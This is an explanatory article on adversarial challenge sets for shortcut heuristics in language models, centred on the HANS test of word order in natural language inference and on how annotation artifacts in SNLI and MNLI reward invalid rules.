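# Adversarial tests for shortcut heuristics in language models: word order and who did what to whom

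## What a shortcut is and why ordinary tests miss it

An adversarial test for a shortcut heuristic is a set of ordinary sentences on which a simple but invalid rule gives the wrong answer. Researchers use such tests to find out whether a language model has learned a task or only a rule that fits most examples of it. In the classic case, *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested BERT, a Google language model that was then among the best at judging whether one sentence implies another. BERT scored about 84% on the usual test of that skill. But it wrongly judged that a sentence like "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". It scored 0% on such pairs, where random guessing would have scored 50%.

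A score that far below chance suggests that the model is applying a rule. The rule is probably that if the second sentence uses only words from the first, it follows from the first. This is called the lexical overlap heuristic. It is a shortcut heuristic, a simple rule that gives the right answer on most training examples but is not a valid way to do the task.

### Agent, patient and reversible sentences

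The one who does an action is its agent, and the one who undergoes it is its patient. English marks the two mainly by word order. In a plain active sentence the agent comes before the verb and the patient after it, but other constructions break this pattern. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, give the example of a tiger and a panther. "The tiger punched the panther" and "the panther was punched by the tiger" describe the same event, although the nouns come in opposite orders. "The tiger was punched by the panther" keeps the tiger first but makes it the patient. With a relative clause, one noun can have both roles. In "The athlete who the judges admired called the manager", the athlete is the agent of the calling and the patient of the admiring. A reader therefore has to combine word order with the construction to work out who did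 what.

Often, though, a reader can skip the grammar because only one reading makes sense. Given only the words "chew", "bones" and "dogs", a reader can tell that the dogs do the chewing. In *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens. They took the verb, subject and object from naturally occurring clauses, removed the grammatical endings, and showed people the verb followed by the two nouns in random order. English speakers correctly identified which noun did the action about 89% of the time, and Russian speakers about 87%. The researchers conclude that speakers need grammatical cues to convey who did what to whom in at most 10 to 15% of such clauses.

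That estimate may be a little low, since a person with no idea still picks the right noun half the time. In the first English experiment, more than 90% of answers were correct for 71% of the items, which is perhaps a better guide to how many clauses can be understood from the words alone. On the other hand, participants saw no surrounding text, and the study left out clauses with pronouns, which made up about 85% of the original English sample. The form of a pronoun often shows its role ("they" against "them"). When clauses with pronouns are included, Mahowald and colleagues estimate that English word order is redundant in roughly 95% of transitive clauses. Either way, a model that ignored word order could do well on natural text.

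A test of grammar therefore needs reversible sentences, in which either noun could plausibly be the agent and the meanings of the words give no help. *The Neurofunctional Correlates of Morphosyntactic and Thematic Impairments in Aphasia* (Beber, Bontempi and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a boy eating an apple, where only the boy could be eating, with a man hugging a woman, where the woman might just as well be hugging the man. The review reports that people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, largely understand irreversible sentences but have substantial trouble with reversible ones. Knowledge of the world can help a listener understand an irreversible sentence even when they can't process its grammar.

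This is why the test sets in this field are full of doctors, lawyers, judges and actors, any of whom can visit, advise or thank any other. Denning and colleagues chose reversible sentences for the same reason when they examined four language models in 2025, noting that natural text probably contains few hard cases. In all four models, the internal representations of two sentences with exchanged roles were more alike than those of an active sentence and its passive paraphrase. People judged the active and passive sentences to be more alike. Some of BERT's attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, did encode the roles, so the information was not entirely missing.

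### Natural language inference and fine-tuning

The task BERT failed is natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. The premise implies the hypothesis, in the everyday sense used here, if a typical reader who accepted the premise would take the hypothesis to be true.

Most of the models in this line of work learned the task from a dataset called MNLI. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced it in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They gave paid workers a line from a real source, such as a travel guide, a government report or a telephone call, and asked for three new sentences: one definitely correct given the line (labeled *entailment*), one that might be correct (*neutral*), and one definitely incorrect (*contradiction*). For the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian",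 a worker wrote "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy", which is labeled neutral because there are other reasons to eat cheese. MNLI's training set has 392,702 such pairs.

Challenge sets about word order often merge *neutral* and *contradiction* into a single label, *non-entailment*. For example, the premise "The judge helped the actor" does not rule out the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge", though many readers would take it to suggest that the actor did not help. Either way, the hypothesis does not follow from the premise, so the correct label is *non-entailment*.

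Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, first trained the model on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, mainly by hiding 15% of the word pieces and training it to predict them from the words on both sides. This pretraining needs no human labels and gives the model a broad statistical knowledge of English. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to one task using labelled examples, such as those in MNLI. For NLI, the model takes the premise and hypothesis together as one sequence and produces a list of numbers that represents the pair (768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT). A new output layer converts that list into a probability for each of the three labels. This layer has only 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights, but fine-tuning also adjusts all of the roughly 110 million parameters from pretraining.

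Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to lower the average loss, which measures how wrong the model's outputs are. If the model gives the correct label a probability of *p*, the loss on that example is −ln *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1, about 0.69 when *p* is one half, and very large when the model is confident and wrong. The loss doesn't depend on how the model arrived at that probability, so a sound inference and a rule that happens to work get the same loss if they give the correct label the same probability.

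### How a bad rule scores 95%

A small example shows what follows from this. Suppose the task is to name the agent of a reversible sentence, and that of every 100 training sentences 95 are active and 5 are passive. Consider the first-noun rule, which names the first noun in the sentence as the agent. It is right on all 95 active sentences and wrong on all 5 passives. Now test it on 1,000 new sentences from the same source. About 950 will be active and 50 passive, so the score is

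0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 0% = 95%.

Suppose a second model handles both constructions properly but makes a random error on one sentence in twenty. Its score is 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 95%, which is also 95%. The two have the same average, even though the first-noun rule gets every passive wrong. If the second model made slightly more errors, it would rank below the first-noun rule.

The proportions are plausible. Stella and Engelhardt (2022), in *Use of Parsing Heuristics in the Comprehension of Passive Sentences*, cite corpus studies in which about 95% of written English sentences and 99% of spoken ones are active. People also use the first-noun rule, and it sometimes leads them to misread passives. But the rule's accuracy depends on the kind of text. *Nominalization and Alternations in Biomedical Language* reports that passives, broadly defined, made up 29.3% of the verbs counted in the biomedical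 text it analyzed. If that share held for sentences with two reversible nouns, the first-noun rule would score only about 71%, and someone would probably notice the errors.

The same arithmetic explains why training does little to dislodge the rule. A model that gives two nouns equal probability has an average loss of 0.69. A model that always gives the first noun a probability of 0.95 has an average loss of −(0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05), or about 0.20. The rule therefore removes about 71% of the loss. Learning the passive can remove at most the remaining 0.20, and only 5 examples in 100 favor it over the rule. McCoy and colleagues describe the result as "little incentive" to learn more.

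With enough passives and enough training, a model may well learn to treat them differently, and in this toy case the words "was" and "by" make that easy. But the simplest fix is another shortcut, which is to choose the last noun instead of the first whenever the sentence contains "by". A model using this rule would score 100% on an ordinary test set from this source, so even a perfect score doesn't show which rule a model has learned. The rule would still fail on "The tourist by the actor called the author", where "by" only describes where the tourist was standing.

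An ordinary test set here means examples from the same source as the training data. A challenge set is a test set designed so that any model following a specific shortcut must fail a known part of it. A crude challenge set for the first-noun rule would contain 500 active and 500 passive sentences, scored separately. The rule would get 100% on the active sentences and 0% on the passive ones, while the model with random slips would get about 95% on both.

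Changing the subject matter of the test is not enough to expose a shortcut. MNLI has a second test set from five genres that do not appear in the training data, including letters and face-to-face conversation. In Devlin and colleagues' results, the smaller BERT model scored 83.4% on this set and 84.6% on the test set from the genres it had trained on. Workers had written the hypotheses in much the same way for both sets, so a rule that worked on one could also work on the other.

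Separate scores can also show which shortcut a model follows. The first-noun rule and the lexical overlap heuristic give different answers on some NLI pairs. McCoy and colleagues reported BERT's accuracy on each sentence pattern in HANS, their challenge set, and three of the patterns are enough to separate the two rules:

| Premise and hypothesis | Correct answer | First-noun rule | Lexical overlap heuristic | BERT's accuracy (2019) |
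|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The doctor visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctor" | non-entailment | right | wrong | 0% |
| "The doctor was visited by the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctor" | entailment | wrong | right | 100% |
| "The doctor was visited by the lawyer" / "The doctor visited the lawyer" | non-entailment | wrong | wrong | 0% |

BERT's results match the lexical overlap column exactly. A model that took the first noun as the agent would have passed the first row and failed the second, so BERT was not doing that. The match does not prove that BERT applied the overlap rule, because a model that always answered "entailment" would produce the same three numbers. BERT's 84% on MNLI, where the three labels are about equally common, rules out that simplest alternative.

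### Shortcut learning beyond language

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gathers examples from across machine learning, not just language, and defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. In its toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learns location and ignores shape, so it classifies new pictures correctly when they keep this arrangement and does no better than guessing when they don't. Location and shape both fit the training labels, so the training pictures did not establish shape as the intended rule. In a real case, a system for detecting pneumonia in X-ray scans did well at some hospitals and surprisingly badly at new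 ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scans, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. Geirhos and colleagues attribute such results partly to the data and partly to the training method, since the usual loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor and the usual optimizers favor simple functions.

They also concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". That can be a problem for pictures, but it is much less of one for agent and patient. English grammar determines who visited whom, so a model that answers otherwise is wrong by a standard nobody disputes.

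### What "adversarial example" means here

In computer vision, "adversarial" usually describes a tiny change to an image, often invisible to a person, that makes a network misclassify the image. Geirhos and colleagues argue that shortcut learning explains at least part of this, because the change disturbs patterns the network relies on and people do not see. In work on chatbots, the word more often describes an attack on a model's safeguards, such as a prompt written to extract an answer the developer trained the model to refuse.

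An adversarial example for a shortcut heuristic is a normal, readable sentence, or pair of sentences, that a test writer has chosen because the shortcut gives the wrong answer on it. The writer needs no access to the model's internals and does not have to disguise anything. A sentence in such a test can be as ordinary as "The doctor visited the lawyer."

It also differs from an example picked only because models get it wrong. ImageNet-A, for instance, is a collection of natural photographs that several leading image models consistently misclassified. The photographs are unaltered and a person can name what is in them, but a model's mistake on one does not show which rule caused it. The doctor-and-lawyer pair is designed to test a guess about the rule, and a model's passing it is evidence against that guess.

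## Finding a shortcut that the training data rewards

A challenge set tests one guess about the rule a model has learned. The best guesses to test are invalid rules that would still have lowered the model's loss in training. Researchers have found such rules by counting how often a rule gives the right label in the training data, by training a model on only part of each example, and by thinking about how people wrote the examples.

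### Counting how often a rule is right

McCoy and colleagues counted the successes and failures of three rules in the MNLI training set. The first, the lexical overlap heuristic, ignores word order, and the other two are stricter versions of it. For the subsequence heuristic, the hypothesis must be an unbroken stretch of the premise, such as "the actor danced" in "The doctor near the actor danced". For the constituent heuristic, it must be a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as "the artist slept" in "If the artist slept, the actor ran". These examples show that even the stricter rules are invalid, because the doctor danced in the first and the artist may not have slept in the second.

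| Rule | Pairs it gets right | Pairs it gets wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89.2% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 94.7% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 94.5% |

Each row includes the rows below it, so subtracting the second row from the first leaves the pairs in which the hypothesis uses the premise's words but is not an unbroken stretch of it. Argument swaps belong to this group. The overlap rule is right on 884 of these pairs and wrong on 189, an accuracy of about 82%. The rule is least accurate on this group, but a model would still gain by following it.

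The 2,419 pairs with full overlap make up only 0.6% of MNLI's training set, and a model that got all 261 exceptions wrong would lose about 0.07 percentage points of training accuracy.

A model could also fit about half of the exceptions without giving up the overlap rule. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care". These pairs could teach the model that overlap is unreliable, but it could instead add a second shortcut, which is to answer "contradiction" whenever only the premise has a negation. That would account for all 133 without any grammar, leaving 128 exceptions, or about one training pair in 3,000. One of these is a real word-order swap, in which "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" does not imply "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

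There is some evidence that models learn this second shortcut. For *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference*, McCoy and Linzen (2018) wrote 88 pairs such as "The Knights believed the story was awful" and "The Knights believed the story", where the correct answer is non-entailment. Five recurrent neural networks, an older design than BERT, got between 3% and 24% of them right after training on MNLI. Most of their correct answers were on premises that contained an irrelevant negation, such as "They heard the tapes are of no importance", where the negation doesn't affect whether anyone heard the tapes. When McCoy and Linzen removed the negation words, no network scored above 3%.

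The exact wording of a candidate rule can greatly change how many examples support it. SNLI, the dataset on which MNLI was modeled, uses photo captions as premises. In *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018) ranked SNLI's sentence pairs by the proportion of words the two sentences shared. Of the top 1,000 pairs, 50.8% were entailments, 40.7% were neutral and 8.5% were contradictions, so the rule "high overlap means entailment" would be right for only about half of them.

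Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, instead checked whether the premise contained every word of the hypothesis. It did for 8.8% of entailed hypotheses and 0.2% of the others. Since the three labels are about equally common, a hypothesis whose words all appear in the premise is entailed roughly 96% of the time. The ranking probably favors pairs of nearly identical sentences, in which one changed word can alter the meaning, while Gururangan and colleagues' count picks out short hypotheses cut from longer captions.

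What a model can represent also matters. One model that McCoy and colleagues tested compares the words of the two sentences without any information about their order. It cannot distinguish a sentence from its argument swap, so it has to rely on some rule about which words appear. BERT does receive word order, so in its case the count shows only that the overlap rule would have been rewarded in training.

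### Training on the hypothesis alone

Counting can only test a rule that the researcher already has in mind, but another method, the partial-input baseline, can reveal candidates that nobody has thought of. In NLI, the researcher deletes the premise from every training and test example, trains a new model on the hypotheses and their labels, and measures its accuracy. The hypothesis alone should not reveal whether it follows from the deleted premise, so accuracy should be close to that of always giving the most common label, which is about 35% on SNLI and MNLI.

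It is much higher. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier whose only input is which words and pairs of adjacent words appear. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, and 53.9% and 52.3% on MNLI's two test sets. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports slightly higher scores for a neural network, with 69.0% on SNLI, and 55.5% and 55.2% on MNLI's two development sets. The patterns behind these scores are usually called annotation artifacts, meaning traces of how people produced the data.

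To find these patterns, Poliak and colleagues took each word and calculated how often it occurred with each label. Some words nearly give the answer away:

| Label | Giveaway words in SNLI, with the share of their occurrences that have this label |
|---|---|
| entailment | "instrument" (90%), "Humans" (88%), "activity" (86%) |
| neutral | "tall" (93%), "birthday" (85%), "because" (83%) |
| contradiction | "Nobody" (100%), "sleeping" (88%), "cat" (84%) |

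Gururangan and colleagues found that "some" and "something" were among the words most strongly associated with entailment in MNLI, "because" and "many" with neutral, and "nothing" with contradiction. Length also helps predict the label. In SNLI, about half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

A model can score well without the premise by using ordinary knowledge about the world rather than an accident of the data. Poliak and colleagues tested hypothesis-only models on ten datasets, and on six the models did better than always guessing the most common label. On one of them the model scored 86.6%, above the best published result for models that read both sentences (80.6%). Many of that dataset's hypotheses state that something was sentient or aware, and a model can learn that experts are sentient and campaigns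 are not. Because this knowledge is enough to score well, the dataset is a poor test of inference.

These scores also don't show what a model does when it has the premise too. Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into Easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and Hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models given both sentences scored 87.6% on the Easy part of MNLI's first test set and 64.1% on the Hard part. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. But a model that used only the hypothesis, and used it in the same way as the classifier, would have scored 0% on the Hard part, so the premise was making a large difference.

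Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this more directly. They took SNLI examples that simple models had already labeled correctly, most of them probably thanks to artifacts, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a caption about a girl walking an ox in a green field, so they rewrote the caption to have the girl riding the ox in the Sahara. A model that ignored the premise would keep its old answer. RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, gave the new correct answer 76% to 90% of the time for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% of the time when the label changed from neutral to entailment. A giveaway word is therefore a good candidate for a challenge set,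 but its existence doesn't establish that a full model depends on it.

A low hypothesis-only score doesn't guarantee clean data either. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed this by adding a code word to each premise and each hypothesis. Code word A in the premise meant entailment if the hypothesis had B, neutral if it had D and contradiction if it had F, and the other code words worked the same way. The two code words together determine the label, though neither reveals anything about it alone.

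Lexical overlap is also visible only when the premise and hypothesis are compared. The hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctor" doesn't show whether its premise used the same words, so a hypothesis-only model could not have exposed the shortcut that led BERT to fail. Such patterns exist in real data too. When Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only version of BERT the last noun of each SNLI premise, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, which is about 15% fewer errors.

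### Reasoning from how people wrote the examples

The workers' task helps explain both the giveaway words and the overlap counts. According to *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), which introduced SNLI, the dataset's workers had to write one hypothesis for each label, as MNLI's did. A worker who wants to finish quickly can leave out a detail to get an entailment, or add a plausible purpose to get a neutral sentence. For a contradiction, the worker can write that the people in the photograph are sleeping, which is incompatible with almost any other activity. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that "cat" signals contradiction because so many of the photographs show dogs.

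The instructions probably also contributed. Their example paired the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" with the entailment "There are animals outdoors". "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words that Gururangan and colleagues found most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI.

The same reasoning leads to the overlap rule. A worker who makes an entailment by deleting words from the premise produces a hypothesis that overlaps completely with the premise and nearly always follows from it. Writing a hypothesis that overlaps completely but doesn't follow takes more thought. Few people asked for a false statement about "The book on the table is blue" would write "The table is blue" when they could simply write that the book is red. McCoy and Linzen conjectured that untrained writers would hardly ever produce such pairs. The counts in MNLI fit this conjecture, and because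 MNLI draws on several genres, McCoy and colleagues expect the same shortage in any NLI dataset that crowdworkers write this way.

Using language models in place of the workers does not solve the problem, at least without careful filtering. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave SNLI's instructions to three 2023 models, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and had each write hypotheses for a third of the training captions. A hypothesis-only BERT scored between 86% and 96% on the results, against 72% on the human-written version. Much as the workers used "sleeping", GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in its 133,629 training pairs, mostly in contradictions. In Mistral's data, 99% of the sentences that start with "There" are in entailments, perhaps because the example in the instructions begins with that word.

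### Measuring how unusual a correlation is

A split of 2,158 to 261 is obviously lopsided. Most candidates are less clear, and a word that occurs three times can have the same label each time by luck. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a statistic that takes frequency into account. They start from the assumption that in a real test of language understanding, no single feature of the input should reveal anything about the label. The word "amazing", for instance, can appear in a negative film review if the writer is being sarcastic. They call tasks that meet this assumption competency problems. With three equally common labels, each feature should occur with each label a third of the time, and the statistic measures how far the data depart from that:

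z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of examples that have the feature, p̂ is the share of them that have the label in question, and p₀ is the share expected if the feature were uninformative. The denominator is the standard error, which is the typical size of a deviation due to chance. Gardner and colleagues applied the formula mainly to single words, but it works for any property that an example either has or lacks. For full lexical overlap and the label "entailment" in MNLI, p̂ is 2,158/2,419 = 0.892, p₀ is 1/3 and n is 2,419:

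z = (0.892 − 0.333) / √(0.333 × 0.667 / 2,419) = 0.559 / 0.0096 ≈ 58.

For comparison, Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words in SNLI at a 1% significance level, with a strict correction for the number of tests. The corrected threshold is a z of about 5.

The value of z depends on both how reliable a rule is and how many examples it applies to, so a more reliable rule can have a smaller z. The subsequence and constituent heuristics are right more often than lexical overlap, but their z values are only about 48 and 42, respectively, because they apply to fewer pairs. For a given p̂, four times as many examples double z. A very common word can therefore have a high z even if it is only slightly associated with one label. If a word occurred in 50,000 examples and 36% of them were neutral, its z would be about 13.

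Earlier rankings, which depended mostly on p̂, tended to miss such words. In SNLI, "for" and "to" have the two highest z values for the neutral label. To see whether models pick up on these milder patterns, Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to an ALBERT model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label a higher probability for the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. They concede that single-word inputs are very unnatural and may not show how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

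Collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove the imbalance. Suppose that in a task with two labels, a word would occur equally often with each, but writers discard a fraction r of the sentences that combine it with the label they don't expect. The word will then occur with the expected label 1/(2 − r) of the time, or two thirds of the time if r is one half. A larger dataset doesn't change this proportion, but it makes the imbalance easier to detect.

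### Whether a correlation makes a rule a shortcut

Gardner and colleagues go further and call every simple correlation of this kind spurious. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that a correlation alone cannot show that a feature is spurious. Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" both tend to appear in positive reviews. In the sentence "the pizza was amazing", changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the review positive, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" makes it negative. Both words fail the statistical test, yet only "pizza" is irrelevant to the correct answer.

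Even a well-made dataset can fail the test. Eisenstein shows that for every word to be uninformative, negated and plain sentences would have to be equally common in positive and negative reviews, which is almost never true of real text. A word can also pass the test and still matter. In a perfectly balanced dataset, "not" doesn't predict the label by itself, but adding it to a sentence can reverse the meaning. Eisenstein concludes that finding the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task.

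Balancing the data until z is near zero does not fully solve the problem either. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, illustrate this with four training phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can memorize the two-word phrases, and it will then misjudge "not very good" because that phrase contains "very good". Balancing the two-word phrases as well would leave the model nothing to learn from. Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that some correlations are worth learning as defaults for when the context is incomplete, such as people usually being happy to receive a gift.

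*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the label from features that affect the label but don't determine it alone, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks.

Lexical overlap is of the second kind. The premise "The doctor visited the lawyer" entails an identical hypothesis, but not one in which "lawyer" is changed to "judge". A model can therefore reasonably treat overlap as evidence of entailment, but it is mistaken to treat overlap as enough, and argument swaps expose this mistake. Recognizing it takes only a knowledge of English, the kind of knowledge Eisenstein asks for. The z of 58 has a more limited use, as a sign that training on MNLI would have rewarded the overlap rule.

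Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument for defaults does not justify the mistake either, because a default is useful when information is missing, and here the premise states who visited whom.

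## Writing test items from templates

Training on MNLI rewards the overlap rule, but MNLI contains too few exceptions to show whether a model follows it. McCoy and colleagues therefore produced thousands of new exceptions from templates. A template is a sentence pattern with blanks for a program to fill, such as "The N1 V the N2", where N1 and N2 are nouns and V is a verb. If the premise has this pattern and the hypothesis has the pattern "The N2 V the N1", every pair is an argument swap. The correct label is *non-entailment* whichever words the program picks, so the researchers only had to label each pattern once.

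### How HANS is built

HANS tests the lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent heuristics. For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five patterns on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. Here is one of each:

| Heuristic | Pair it gets right (entailment) | Pair it gets wrong (non-entailment) |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The lawyer was advised by the actor" / "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctors visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
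| Subsequence | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" / "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The senator near the lawyer danced" / "The lawyer danced" |
| Constituent | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" / "The actor slept" | "The lawyers resigned, or the artist slept" / "The artist slept" |

The program generated 1,000 pairs for each pattern, or 10,000 per heuristic and 30,000 in all. Each of the thirty patterns is a subcase with its own score. Most subcases combine a few closely related templates. For instance, a phrase like "near the lawyer" describes the subject of the sentence in one template and the object in another.

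Because the heuristics are nested, a single pair can fall under all three. "The artist slept" is a complete clause of its premise, so it is also an unbroken stretch of the premise and uses only the premise's words. McCoy and colleagues therefore ensured that no pair written for a broad heuristic also falls under a narrower one. In the lexical overlap group, the hypothesis always skips or reorders some of the premise's words. In the subsequence group, the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise but never a complete grammatical unit within it.

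With the groups kept apart, each heuristic predicts a different set of failures on the non-entailed pairs:

| Heuristic the model follows | Lexical overlap group | Subsequence group | Constituent group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Subsequence | no prediction | wrong | wrong |
| Constituent | no prediction | no prediction | wrong |

If the groups had overlapped, a model that followed only the constituent heuristic would have failed some pairs in every group, and might have seemed to ignore word order altogether.

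### Ruling out other explanations

The first control keeps the sentences reversible, so that a model can't reject a hypothesis like "The book read the student" just because books don't read. McCoy and colleagues took their core vocabulary from earlier work by Allyson Ettinger and colleagues, in which every noun is plausible as either the one acting or the one acted on. McCoy's team chose the extra words that some templates needed by hand.

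A control on the verbs addresses the opposite problem, that a model might fail only because its training data lacked the relevant construction. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not imply "The doctor believed the lawyer", but recognizing this requires knowing that a whole clause can follow "believed". A model that had only seen phrases like "I believed the man" couldn't fairly be expected to know that. McCoy and colleagues therefore used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in each construction the template needs. Fifty examples give a model a chance to learn the construction but don't guarantee that it will. This control mattered most for the models trained only on MNLI, because BERT had also seen billions of words in pretraining, which probably included many examples of these constructions.

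The third control is using two labels instead of MNLI's three, so that a model doesn't lose points over the unclear line between *neutral* and *contradiction*. All the models still produced a probability for each of the three labels, so McCoy and colleagues took the most probable label and counted both *neutral* and *contradiction* as *non-entailment*.

This procedure could be unfair to a model that splits its probability between *neutral* and *contradiction*. If a model gave *entailment* 0.40, *neutral* 0.35 and *contradiction* 0.25, the procedure would record "entailment", although the model put 0.60 on the other two labels together. McCoy and colleagues tried adding the *neutral* and *contradiction* probabilities and found little difference, because the models nearly always gave one label more than half of the total. Models trained on two labels from the start also did poorly, with BERT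 scoring 4%, 2% and 20% on the non-entailed pairs of the three groups.

Merging the labels also changes the accuracy expected from guessing. A model that picked one of the three original labels at random would get 33% of the entailed pairs and 67% of the non-entailed pairs right, rather than 50% of each. Accuracy near zero on the non-entailed pairs is therefore further below chance than it would be if chance were 50%.

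The choice of patterns removes two more shortcuts. In McCoy and Linzen's pilot study, networks got some answers right only because the premise contained an irrelevant negation, and none of the thirty patterns in HANS contains "not" or "no". Most constructions in the lexical overlap group also appear with both labels, so a model that answered "non-entailment" to every passive premise, for example, would get the entailed passives wrong.

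Argument swaps are an exception because HANS has no entailed version of them. Any hypothesis that follows from "The doctor visited the lawyer" and uses only its words is an unbroken stretch of that sentence, such as "The doctor visited", so it would belong with the narrower heuristics.

### What four models scored in 2019

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. They chose three of them because each represents sentences differently. Decomposable Attention is a bag-of-words model, which means it receives no word order. ESIM is a recurrent network that reads each sentence word by word, in both directions. SPINN combines words into phrases by following a researcher-supplied parse tree, a diagram of the sentence's grammatical structure. The fourth model, BERT, performed best on MNLI.

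| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailed pairs | Non-entailed, lexical overlap | Non-entailed, subsequence | Non-entailed, constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 95% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 97% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

All four models answered "entailment" for nearly every pair. Half the pairs are entailments, so a single average over the whole set would have hidden this. BERT's average is about 55% and the other three are within a point of 50%, which would look like guessing.

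The results only slightly support the idea that a model's architecture determines which heuristic it adopts. The bag-of-words model can only use lexical overlap, but a model that reads in sequence might rely on the subsequence heuristic, and a model built on parse trees might rely on the constituent heuristic. SPINN, which uses parse trees, did better than the other three models on the subsequence pairs, perhaps because the subsequences in that group are not units in its parse trees. But it failed most pairs in every group, including the constituent pairs.

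SPINN had the lowest MNLI score of the four models, but it did better than ESIM on all three non-entailed groups in HANS. Because the two models had the same training data, McCoy and colleagues conclude that MNLI contains some evidence against the heuristics and that SPINN's structure let it use that evidence.

The bag-of-words model's failure was partly unavoidable. For the premise "The authors were supported by the tourists", the hypotheses "The tourists supported the authors" and "The authors supported the tourists" contain the same words, so the model must give both the same answer, though only the first follows from the premise. Its scores on the two passive subcases therefore have to add up to 100%, and they were 100% and 0%. BERT got the same two scores, but its input didn't force it to treat the two hypotheses alike, so its failure reflects something about what it learned.

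*UNMASK* (2026) confirms BERT's result. Over three new training runs, BERT averaged about 10%, 1% and 5% accuracy on the non-entailed pairs of the three groups. Larger models do better, but some still tend to label non-entailed pairs as entailed. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two fairly small open models from 2024, got about 99% of the entailed pairs right but only 42 to 43% of the non-entailed ones.

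### What the subcases add

BERT's 16% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs averages five quite different scores. The table below lists them with its scores on the matching entailed patterns. The last column shows how much more often BERT answered "entailment" when that was correct than when it was not. For conjunctions, BERT answered "entailment" for 77% of the entailed pairs and 61% of the non-entailed pairs, a difference of 16 points.

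| Construction | Non-entailed example | Correct on entailed pairs | Correct on non-entailed pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument swap | "The senators mentioned the artist" / "The artist mentioned the senators" | no such pairs | 0% | – |
| Passive | "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers" | 100% | 0% | 0 points |
| Relative clause | "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" / "The banker called the tourists" | 99% | 18% | 17 points |
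| Prepositional phrase | "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager" | 100% | 25% | 25 points |
| Conjunction | "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" / "The presidents saw the tourists" | 77% | 39% | 16 points |

BERT's scores of 100% and 0% on the passives show that it gave the same answer whichever noun the hypothesis named as the agent. They suggest that it would also accept other passives with the roles reversed. A merely low score, such as 25%, would give little idea of how a model would handle a new sentence, because it could come from weak grammar, unfamiliar words or frequent guessing.

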